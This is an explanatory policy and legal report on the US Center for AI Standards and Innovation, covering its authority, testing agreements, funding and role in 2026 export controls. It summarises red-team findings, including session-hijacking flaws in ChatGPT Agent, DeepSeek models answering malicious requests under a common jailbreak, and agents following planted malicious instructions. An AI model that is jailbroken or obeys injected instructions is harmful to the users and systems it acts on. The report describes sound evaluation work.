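Chris Fall, a senior adviser at Commerce who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over in April 2026. He resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. Arvind Raman, the Director of NIST, became acting head of the center, and Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It does not appear to have done so by early December, which would leave Raman in charge. In October, Reuters reported that officials from the center were to move to the White House.

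Section 22A gives its powers to NIST's Director, so Raman, who also runs the center, holds them directly and needs no delegation. This arrangement is legally simple, but it serves the center less well, because the center has to share its head with the rest of a large agency while the administration is asking more of the center.

### Changing the center without Congress

Two presidents and their Commerce Secretaries founded the center, kept it, gave it a different mission and renamed it twice. None of these steps needed a new law. An administration could also close the center without a new law, as Commerce did with NIST's nanotechnology center in 2020.

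The consortium is the only part of this history in which outsiders had a say. Each member has a signed CRADA, so when NIST changed the research program, it had to send every member with an active agreement a draft amendment to sign. The amended terms also limit what members may say publicly about the consortium to a short approved statement. A member that dislikes the new direction can refuse to sign, but Congress has had no similar chance to reject it.

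## What can the center do under present law, and what can it not do?

The center can test an AI model if the developer agrees or has already made the model available for anyone to download. It can also protect companies' secrets, publish findings and write voluntary guidance. It cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or make a developer fix a fault. When the Trump administration wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls, which a different bureau of the Commerce Department runs.

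### How the center tests a company's model

The center needs a voluntary agreement with the developer to get access to a model that is not public. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024. Those agreements provided for access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

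The developer then gives the center access to the model, often in a version with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal.

The tests concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Cyber skills are the easiest to measure because a model either breaks into a test program or fails to. Chemical and biological tests rely more on written questions and expert judgment, because testers can't safely follow a model's instructions for making a nerve agent to see if they work. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the center, to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes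 first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests, and they also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the center convenes.

The center reports its findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. For example, OpenAI said in September 2025 that the center had found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the session and impersonate the user on other websites, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

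The center does not have to publish anything. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but the public has seen detailed results from only a few. The fullest recent reports are on Chinese open-weight models, which the center can download and test without asking the developer.

### Memoranda and research agreements

NIST called the 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding. Such a memorandum usually records what two parties intend to do without creating obligations a court would enforce. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Jackson (2024) described these two as not legally binding.

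Members of NIST's AI consortium sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, a federal laboratory and an outside party can use a CRADA to carry out specified research that fits the laboratory's mission. The laboratory may contribute staff, services and equipment but cannot pay the partner, while the partner may also contribute money. The two sides can agree in advance on who will have rights to any inventions.

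| Partner | Date | Form | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium members | From 2024 | CRADA | Shared research on AI measurement |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Memorandum of understanding at first | Testing models before and after release |
| General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency | Early 2026 | Memorandum of understanding | Evaluating AI that agencies may buy |
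| OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software | March 2026 | CRADA | Ways to run evaluations while keeping data and models private |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | Announced only as "agreements" | Testing before release, and research |

The legal form of the center's current agreements with companies is unclear. The center renegotiated its earlier agreements, which MeriTalk identifies as those with Anthropic and OpenAI, to reflect Secretary Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. The current agreements may be CRADAs, new memoranda or the more flexible "other transactions". Their form affects how well the law protects the test results.

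### What keeps shared material secret

The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release their records to anyone who requests them, unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", which includes a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. An unreleased model and its technical documents should meet that test easily. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime.

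The center's own test results come from the government, so Exemption 4 may not cover them unless they reveal something the company supplied.

The CRADA statute fills most of this gap. Congress barred laboratories from disclosing a partner's confidential information, and it also let them withhold some of the results of joint research for up to five years. The results must be ones that would have counted as confidential if the partner had supplied them. A developer with only a memorandum does not get this second protection. It would matter most for a finding such as a new way around a model's safeguards, which the developer would want to fix before anyone published it. (Classified findings have their own exemption.)

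These rules mainly prevent release to the public, and other agencies will probably see at least some results. Congress barred regulators from using information that companies give NIST for its cyber risk work, but neither section 22A nor the CRADA statute has an equivalent rule. A developer that volunteers a model therefore takes some risk that the findings will reach an agency that can act on them.

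### What the center has found

In December 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published the results of their joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1. They tested its skills in cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development. Of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 18 (45 percent) and the best of the other models tested solved 14 (35 percent), a small difference on so few challenges. The clearer finding was that o1 solved three cryptography challenges that none of the other models solved.

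In September 2025 the center compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When given a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Lutnick presented the results as evidence that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, which fits the center's mission but may make foreign readers doubt its neutrality. The center published its methods, so outsiders can check some of the work.

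The assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows these methods in more detail. Z.ai released the model on June 16, 2026, and the center finished its assessment on July 8. Staff downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers. They checked their setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

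The center combined the results of many tests using item response theory, a method from human exams. It assumes that each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and that the chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. The center estimated capability and difficulty from the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, using a scale where a 400-point increase in capability multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model 400 points above a task's difficulty would therefore succeed about 91 percent of the time. A single capability score hides differences between a model that is good at mathematics and one that is good at code. The center partly addressed this by fitting a separate scale for cyber skills.

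On these scales, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The table gives some of the underlying scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on part of the Chrome browser | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 |
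| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answering graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

The models score nearly the same on the science test, but not on PortBench. The center built PortBench and has not released it, so developers cannot have trained on it. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench the center found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. This is a good argument for having a government body test models with unreleased tests.

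The results on misuse were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. However, the center measured only whether it answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model altogether, so the results understate how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

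### Draft guidance

The center also writes guidance on how to test models. Its January 2026 draft, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers tests that a computer can run and score. Another document covers the statistics of evaluation, and a third covers the problems of monitoring AI systems after release (NIST). More recently, the center published practices for preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation (NIST).

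On November 24, 2026, the center released the draft on uplift, SP 2400-801 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). To measure uplift, researchers usually assign people at random to work with or without a model. If 40 percent of those with the model and 25 percent of those without it completed a laboratory task, the uplift would be 15 percentage points.

These studies are slow and expensive, and they are harder to interpret for AI than for a drug. A newer model may replace the one under study before the results are out. The people without the model are also getting better at using other AI tools, so the baseline keeps changing. Guidance on these studies could be useful outside government too, because developers rely on them when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

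Like NIST's other AI guidance, the draft will be voluntary even in its final form.

### What the center cannot do

The center cannot make a company sign an agreement. A company that has signed a memorandum could probably stop cooperating without legal consequences, and even a CRADA commits a company only to what it agreed to. A developer may release a model while the center is still testing it, or after the center has warned of a serious flaw. These limits apply whether or not section 22A covers the tests, because nothing in the NIST Act, including that section, gives the center the power to stop a release.

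The center can still affect a company's business indirectly. Under its memorandum with the General Services Administration, it supports the evaluation of models for USAi, a platform through which federal agencies use AI. A poor result could cost a developer sales, although the purchasing agency decides whether to buy.

Federal hiring rules also limit the center. Unless an exception applies, it has to recruit through open competition and give preference to veterans. Most federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000, and a leading AI company may pay a researcher several times that. NIST's pay system is more flexible than most agencies' but does not remove the cap. The 2022 Act's 15 special appointments help, though the center has to share them with the rest of NIST. Universities and some nonprofits can also lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years at a time, with a possible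 extension, but AI companies cannot use that program. The Action Plan told the center to recruit leading researchers but did not change any of these rules.

### Export controls in June 2026

The Commerce Department has compulsory powers over technology, but they belong to its Bureau of Industry and Security, not to the center. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can restrict exports of sensitive technology. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States may also count as an export. Willful violations can bring fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

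On June 12, 2026, the bureau directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the bureau apparently acted on another company's tip that foreign adversaries could get around the models' limits on finding software flaws. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, the publicly available version (*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*). An AI company may not know which of its customers are foreign nationals, so an order limited to foreigners can affect everyone.

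The center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Chris Fall, then its director, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But those evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article describes a struggle among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

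Export controls are a poor substitute for authority over model releases. They concern foreign access, so they don't clearly allow the government to stop a company from selling a dangerous model to Americans. They also don't require a public test or a published finding. A developer that cooperates with the center therefore can't be sure that a good test result will protect it from export restrictions imposed by another part of the same department.

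### The June order and the September accord

That same month, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for classified testing of the most advanced models' cyber abilities. Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump had rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day period because he thought it would hold back innovation.

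The order assigns this process jointly to the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency rather than to the center. The Commerce Department has only a consultative role, according to the Brennan Center. This fits the center's mission, which is to lead "unclassified" evaluations. But the agreements of May 2026 allow testing in classified settings, so the center could do some of the work if the lead agencies wanted it to. Transformer mentions reports that the center will have a "crucial" part in the White House's work on voluntary standards for models.

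It is unclear what happens if the government has not finished after 30 days, or if it finds a flaw that the developer disputes. Since the process is voluntary, the developer could presumably release the model anyway. The Brennan Center notes that companies may hesitate to do so for fear of retaliation. In February 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military and surveillance uses of Claude.

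The center's role is even less clear under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The center could help write those standards or advise the auditors, but the accord gives it no power over the companies.

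Days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy (Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026)). The announcement followed his meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). The center, which is supposed to be industry's main contact in government, now competes with a body that has much better access to the President.

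### Has the administration sidelined the center?

Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, argues that the administration has sidelined the center. Its main examples are the June export controls and the administration's decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The center was only marginally involved in both. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new leader, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The Commerce Department later removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the May testing agreements. In June the administration reportedly stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models.

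Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. NIST published the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, so the ban on publishing was either brief or had exceptions. The center was still testing advanced models, according to two people familiar with its work. It had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. Fall also held technical meetings with Anthropic during the June dispute. This suggests that the center kept its technical job but had little say in the decisions its work was meant to inform.

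The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff. In the documents they published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several weaknesses and the center with none. Companies may leave out some findings, particularly classified ones, and the center's earlier work on ChatGPT Agent shows that it can find serious flaws. Still, the British institute seems to be doing more of this work on American models than the center is.

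The British institute also has no direct regulatory powers. Transformer attributes the institute's greater influence partly to close links with the rest of government, such as a chief technology officer who also advises the prime minister. If that is right, a President who wanted the center's advice could give it much more influence under present law, without compulsory powers. Moving some of the center's officials to the White House, as planned, could bring their expertise closer to the decisions but leave fewer people to run the tests.

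## Where does the center's money come from, and does funding amount to approval by Congress?

Most of the center's money comes from NIST's general research budget. Congress has let NIST spend up to $10 million a year on the center, but that figure appears only in statements accompanying the appropriations acts, and the acts themselves do not name the center. The center also received $10 million from a government technology fund, which critics called an unlawful diversion. Courts usually require much clearer language than this before they treat funding as approval of an executive branch action.

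### The budget year by year

Fiscal year 2024 began on October 1, 2023, before the Commerce Department announced the institute. When Congress finished that year's appropriations in March 2024, it included up to $10 million to establish the institute, FedScoop reported. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024) lists this as a sum to "reprogram", or move between activities, within a research budget that Congress had just cut from $890 million to $857 million. Any money for the institute therefore had to come from other NIST research.

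The Biden administration asked for $50 million for the institute for 2025, according to the trade newsletter WTTL. Congress never passed a regular spending bill for NIST that year. Instead, it passed a law in March 2025 that extended the 2024 funding structure through September (coalition letter published by Public Knowledge, 2025).

The Trump administration at first requested no increases for any NIST program either, and it proposed cutting the laboratories by 17 percent, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Congress rejected most of the cut. Its explanatory statement for 2026 calls for at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through the center, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

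The administration changed its mind a year later, and NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* asks for $27 million for the center, $16 million more than its existing $11 million. The increase would pay for 34 new positions, including two senior specialists in offensive cyber work. NIST expected to publish eight rapid evaluations of advanced models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it.

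| Fiscal year | President's request for the center | What Congress provided | Transfer from the General Services Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None (the request predated the institute) | Up to $10 million | $5.7 million |
| 2025 | $50 million | Extension of the 2024 funding structure | $4.3 million |
| 2026 | No increase | Up to $10 million | None |
| 2027 | $27 million | Undecided in June 2026 | None requested |

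The center would grow while NIST shrinks. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts NIST's laboratory funding at $843.9 million for 2026, $13.3 million less than the year before. The President's request would cut it to $729.2 million, and the House committee's bill would cut it to $725.4 million.

### The money from the General Services Administration

The $10 million that critics object to is separate from the $10 million in the 2024 statement and came from the Technology Modernization Fund. Congress created the fund in 2017 to improve the government's computer systems, and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. The fund had received a one-time $1 billion from the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021, as MeriTalk noted when GSA announced the institute's award in July 2024.

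Paul Winfree, a budget official in the first Trump administration, argued against the award in National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*. He argued that the fund was for targeted technology upgrades and that the institute had taken the money for its general operations.

Federal agencies generally cannot transfer appropriations to each other, or add outside money to their own budgets, unless a statute allows it. Here, a statute lets GSA transfer money from the fund to another agency under a written agreement, on the recommendation of a board led by the federal chief information officer. GSA pays in installments tied to milestones. NIST records transfers from GSA "for IT modernization" of $4.3 million in 2025 and $5.7 million in 2024. These total exactly $10 million, although neither entry names the institute.

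The harder issue is what NIST could spend the money on. An agency may use an appropriation only for the purposes Congress set. The fund can pay to improve or replace existing federal systems, and can also pay for information technology that agencies across the government will use to work more efficiently and securely.

GSA relied on something like the second purpose in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). It argued that agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI before using it, and that a central testing resource would save the government billions of dollars. Software for testing AI products that agencies plan to buy fits that purpose fairly well. But GSA also listed technical research and safety guidance among the institute's tasks, and Laurie Locascio, then NIST's Director, said the money would "build the foundation" of the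 institute. General running costs would be much harder to defend on that basis.

The transfer itself was therefore probably lawful, and the remaining doubt is about how NIST spent the money. Neither a court nor the Government Accountability Office (GAO) appears to have ruled on it.

Winfree also wrote that the institute appeared to be benefiting from $337 million taken from a rural broadband program. The agency's budget documents do not support this. Apart from money for semiconductor programs, NIST's research account received transfers of $7.2 million in 2024 and $5.8 million in 2025, all from GSA and the Justice Department.

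### What Congress wrote into the act

The 2026 act, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), gives NIST's research account a single sum of $1,249,239,000 for "necessary expenses". Of that, NIST must spend $405,331,366 on outside projects that members of Congress chose, in the amounts listed in a table in the explanatory statement, and may not transfer that money to anything else. The act also reserves $175 million in a different NIST account for a program that helps small manufacturers.

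These are full earmarks because Congress put the restriction, or a direct reference to the table, in the law. The center appears only in the explanatory statement, where the appropriations committees set out how they expect agencies to divide their money. Section 4 of the act gives that statement "the same effect" as one from a conference committee, the group that normally settles differences between House and Senate bills. A conference committee's statement is evidence of what Congress meant but is not itself law.

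The Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service had ended a program for disabled Native American children in the Southwest. Congress had known about the program for years and committees had mentioned it in their reports, but its money came from a lump-sum appropriation. The Court held that the service could spend the lump sum on other lawful purposes, and that expectations in committee reports did not bind it. On that reasoning, NIST could lawfully close the center and use the money for other research.

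The wording gives the center little protection in any case. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so NIST could spend nothing on the center and still comply. For NIST's AI work as a whole, the statement uses "no less than", which sets a minimum.

Officials still have practical reasons to follow these statements. According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies have to submit spending plans within 45 days, and the committees want to approve any cut to a listed activity in advance. Since the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a committee cannot legally block spending by withholding its approval, but it can insist on advance notice, and it writes the agency's next budget.

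### Spending without an authorization

According to GAO's manual *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law*, no general law requires Congress to authorize a program before funding it. The House has an internal rule against unauthorized appropriations, but it often waives the rule, and breaking it has no legal effect once the bill becomes law.

An agency can also spend a lump sum on something no statute names. GAO asks whether the expense contributes to the purpose of the appropriation, whether any law forbids it, and whether Congress has provided for it elsewhere. For the center, the answer depends mainly on whether its work falls within NIST's functions. NIST cites sections 272, 273 and "278b-j" of Title 15 as authority for its research account, a range that includes section 22A without listing it separately.

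The amounts authorized in section 22A ran out after fiscal year 2025, but Congress can still fund the work. When a program's authorization of appropriations has expired, GAO treats a new appropriation as enough authority to continue it, unless there is evidence that Congress wanted the program to stop. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that Congress provided more than $500 billion in 2024 for activities with expired authorizations. Section 22A's duties also remain in force, and the CHIPS and Science Act authorizes sums for NIST's research account as a whole through fiscal year 2027.

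Critics have a better argument under an older law, 31 U.S.C. 1347, which bars an agency that has existed for more than a year from spending federal money without a specific appropriation or specific authorization by law. Senator Richard Russell proposed the rule in 1944 to stop presidents from creating agencies by executive order and then paying for them indefinitely from other funds. Critics could say that the institute was such an agency and that a line in an explanatory statement is not a specific appropriation.

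The argument probably fails because no executive order created the center, and it is a unit of NIST, which has its own statute and appropriation. But the argument would become much stronger if an administration made the center an agency separate from NIST without going to Congress.

### When funding counts as approval

Congress can approve an executive action after the fact, which lawyers call ratification, and it sometimes does so by funding the action. In *Isbrandtsen-Moller Co. v. United States* (1937), a shipping company challenged an executive order that had abolished the US Shipping Board and moved its work to the Commerce Department. The Supreme Court held that Congress had ratified the move. Three appropriations acts had referred to the order and given the department money for that work.

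In *Brooks v. Dewar* (1941), the Court found that Congress had ratified temporary grazing licenses on public land. Officials had repeatedly told Congress about the licenses, and Congress had kept appropriating money from the fees.

The government lost in *Ex parte Endo* (1944), the leading case on the limits of ratification. Mitsuye Endo, a US citizen whose loyalty the government did not dispute, challenged her detention in a camp for Japanese Americans. The government argued that Congress had ratified the detention by funding the agency that ran the camps. The Court answered that an appropriation must "plainly show a purpose to bestow the precise authority which is claimed". Congress had given the agency a lump sum for its whole program and earmarked nothing for detaining loyal citizens.

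Courts have disagreed about how to apply this test. A 1978 reorganization plan moved enforcement of two employment discrimination laws from the Labor Department to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. After *Chadha* cast doubt on the plan's validity, employers challenged the commission's power to sue them. Some appeals courts found that Congress had ratified the plan by funding the commission's work, but in 1984 the appeals court in New York found that it had not. Congress settled the matter that October with a law ratifying all past reorganization plans.

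The center's funding looks much more like the funding in *Endo* than in *Isbrandtsen-Moller*. Its money is part of a lump sum, and the acts do not mention the center or any decision that created it. The 2026 statement mentions advancing "research, standards, and testing", but NIST could already do most of that work. If the Commerce Department claimed that this funding let the center require companies to submit models for testing, it would almost certainly lose.

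The statements are good evidence for a narrower point, that Congress knew about the center and did not object to NIST running it. Winfree's claim that Congress "has never appropriated any funding" for the institute is right about the text of the acts but omits the 2024 statement, which let NIST use up to $10 million to establish the institute.

The center can exist without ratification, and would need it only to exercise a power that Congress had not given to NIST or the Secretary of Commerce.

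### How much the center would need

Supporters in Congress think $10 million is far too little. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, the California Republican sponsoring a bill to write the center into law, offered an amendment to authorize $100 million a year, five times the amount in the bill. He called the lower figure "insufficient" for the responsibilities the center would have, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody yet knew exactly how much the center needed.

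A sum of $100 million would be ten times the center's 2026 ceiling and about 12 percent of NIST's laboratory funding that year. If the appropriations committees gave the center that much without raising NIST's total, the agency would have to take most of the money from its other research, as it did on a much smaller scale in 2024.

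## Do the 2020 provisions give the center a statutory basis?

Section 22A supports most of the center's work but does not create the center. The center has a statutory basis in the sense that NIST may do most of the work and the Commerce Department may group it in a named office, but not in the sense that Congress has created that office. NIST's authority is in doubt for a few tasks that have little to do with measurement, such as opposing foreign regulation of American AI. For some of these, NIST needs powers from outside section 22A, and in one case from outside the NIST Act.

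### Matching the center's functions to the law

The table separates the kinds of work combined in the six functions on the center's mission page. "Section 2" is the NIST Act's general list of functions and activities, and "section 20" is its section on computer security.

| The center's work | Closest part of section 22A | Other support | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on AI security, and help with voluntary standards | (b)(1)(D), (b)(4) and (d) | Sections 2 and 20 | Strong |
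| Voluntary agreements with developers | (b)(5) | The CRADA statute | Strong |
| Finding backdoors and security flaws in foreign models | (b)(1)(D) and (g) | Section 20 | Strong |
| Working with other agencies on evaluation | (g), for testbeds | Section 2 | Strong |
| Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | (b)(1)(D), (E) and (I), and (g) | Section 2 | Good |
| Comparing the capabilities of US and foreign models | (b)(1)(E) | Section 2 | Good |
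| Detecting malign foreign influence | (a)(4) | None clear | Partial |
| Tracking the adoption of foreign AI and international competition | None | Section 2 | Partial |
| "Dominance" of international standards | (b)(4) and (d) | Section 2 | Depends on what dominance means |
| Opposing foreign regulation | None | The Commerce Department's general duty to promote trade | Weak |

The main objection to the testing is that Congress wrote section 22A for research. Subsection (b)(1) lets the Director support "measurement research" and the development of best practices and voluntary standards, and evaluating one company's model is arguably neither. But researchers have to run a benchmark on real models to check it. The center's assessment of GLM-5.2, for example, depended on results from 35 models.

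NIST also tested commercial products long before 2020. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) gives the example of face recognition algorithms, which developers submit voluntarily and NIST has ranked since 2017. In the early 1950s its predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, tested a battery additive called AD-X2 and found it did not work. Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks forced out the bureau's director, Allen Astin, in 1953, then reinstated him after scientists protested. The dispute was over the bureau's results, not its power to test the product.

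Tests for dangerous abilities may not fit under items (D) and (E) in (b)(1), which mostly concern whether a system works safely and reliably. A model that writes a working cyberattack on request has not malfunctioned, and a benchmark for hacking skill measures success at the task. "Safety assurance" in (E) may be broad enough to cover these tests. If not, the Director can rely on item (I), which covers any area the Director considers critical to trustworthy AI. A short signed finding that such testing is critical to trustworthy AI would remove most of the doubt.

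The statutory support for the center's work on foreign models varies more. Looking for a backdoor in a Chinese model fits easily, because section 22A makes no distinction between American and foreign systems and section 20 already requires NIST to research security vulnerabilities. Testing whether that model repeats the Communist Party's positions is harder to fit under the statute. The nearest clause is (a)(4), on standards and guidelines for bias tests. Political slant is a kind of bias, but (a)(4) concerns how to test for it, so the center is on firmer ground when it publishes its method along with its findings.

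Section 22A does not mention international competition. Under the U.S. Code's *§272. Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024), the Secretary, acting through NIST's Director, may advise the President on standards policy "pertaining to the Nation's technological competitiveness", but this does not cover the AI race in general. The same section also lets NIST work with foreign scientific institutions to understand technology abroad, and advise the government on technical problems. These clauses would support a comparison of what American and Chinese models can do, but offer less support for a study of how many companies have adopted the Chinese ones.

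Another clause supports both sides. Section 24 of the NIST Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, lets the Director commission studies of America's "competitive position" in emerging technologies. Congress therefore saw the subject as relevant to NIST, but it told the Director to get those studies from the National Research Council, an outside body of scientists.

The NIST Act does not clearly support opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation. The best source of authority is a separate law, 15 U.S.C. 1512, which requires the Commerce Department to promote foreign and domestic commerce. The Secretary can assign that work to NIST staff, but if the money comes from NIST's research account, the Secretary would have to explain how opposing a foreign government's regulation contributes to scientific research. The US Trade Representative leads trade negotiations, so the center can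 support that work but cannot take it over.

### A voluntary hacking test, step by step

Suppose a developer lets the center test an unreleased model's ability to break into computer systems. Each step relies on a different clause:

1. The developer signs an agreement. Under (b)(5), the Director may agree to whatever terms "the Director considers appropriate", and the CRADA statute offers another route.
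2. Staff choose or build the tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a browser. This is benchmark work under (b)(1)(E).
3. Staff run the model on an isolated network, which is a testbed under (g). Congress gave the example of testbeds that examine attacks "on" AI systems, and here the model is the attacker. But the example follows the word "including", so it does not limit the power.
4. Staff try to get past the model's safeguards. This fits (b)(1)(D), which covers a system's ability to withstand adversarial attacks.
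5. The center judges how much the model would help a real attacker. This is the step most likely to need item (I).
6. The center reports to the developer and to other agencies. Section 2 allows NIST to advise government and industry on technical problems.

The steps for a biological test would be the same, though the center would probably have to rely more on item (I), because fewer of the words in (D) and (E) apply to biology than to computer security.

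### The same test by order

If the Secretary instead ordered the developer to hand over the model within 30 days, there would be no agreement as in the first step, and nothing in section 22A would replace it. The section lets the Director "support" research, "produce" data sets, "establish" testbeds and "enter into" contracts, but none of these powers obliges a company to do anything.

The government's best argument would come from section 2, which NIST's summary of its own authorities quotes as allowing "all actions necessary and appropriate" to accomplish the act's purposes. A similar argument failed at the Supreme Court in 2021, after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned many evictions during the pandemic under a law that let it make regulations it judged necessary to stop disease from spreading. The Court read that power in light of the examples that followed, such as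 fumigation and pest extermination, and found that it did not extend to banning evictions. The list that follows NIST's broad phrase covers assisting industry, maintaining measurement standards and advising people, and an order to surrender an unreleased product would fit poorly with those activities.

The President has also ruled out this kind of order in the AI testing program where it seemed most likely. Under Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity, the voluntary framework does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). A later President could drop that sentence but would still need a statute to impose such a requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats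 mandatory testing before release as something for Congress to consider.

When the government has compelled AI companies, it has used other laws: the Defense Production Act under President Biden and the Export Control Reform Act against Anthropic in June 2026. The letter to Anthropic required a license for access by any foreign person, including the company's own employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

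Even that was legally contestable. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to Just Security. Giving a customer access to an AI model is less clearly an "export" or a "release" of technology, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog treats both questions as obstacles for the government. Commerce withdrew the directive on June 30, 18 days after issuing it (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*).

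The center could be given a compulsory role in one indirect way. Commerce could grant an export license on condition that the company let the center test the model first. The legal requirement would come from the export law, and the center would only run the test. This might work for a developer that wants foreign customers, but it would be weak against one that sells only to Americans.

### Who may set up an office inside NIST

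The White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 5 of 1950* is the clearest authority for organizing the Commerce Department. It moved nearly all the functions of the department's agencies and employees to the Secretary. The Secretary may then authorize "any agency or employee" of the department to perform them, and may move staff, records and unspent funds accordingly. The 1984 law that ratified past reorganization plans covers this one.

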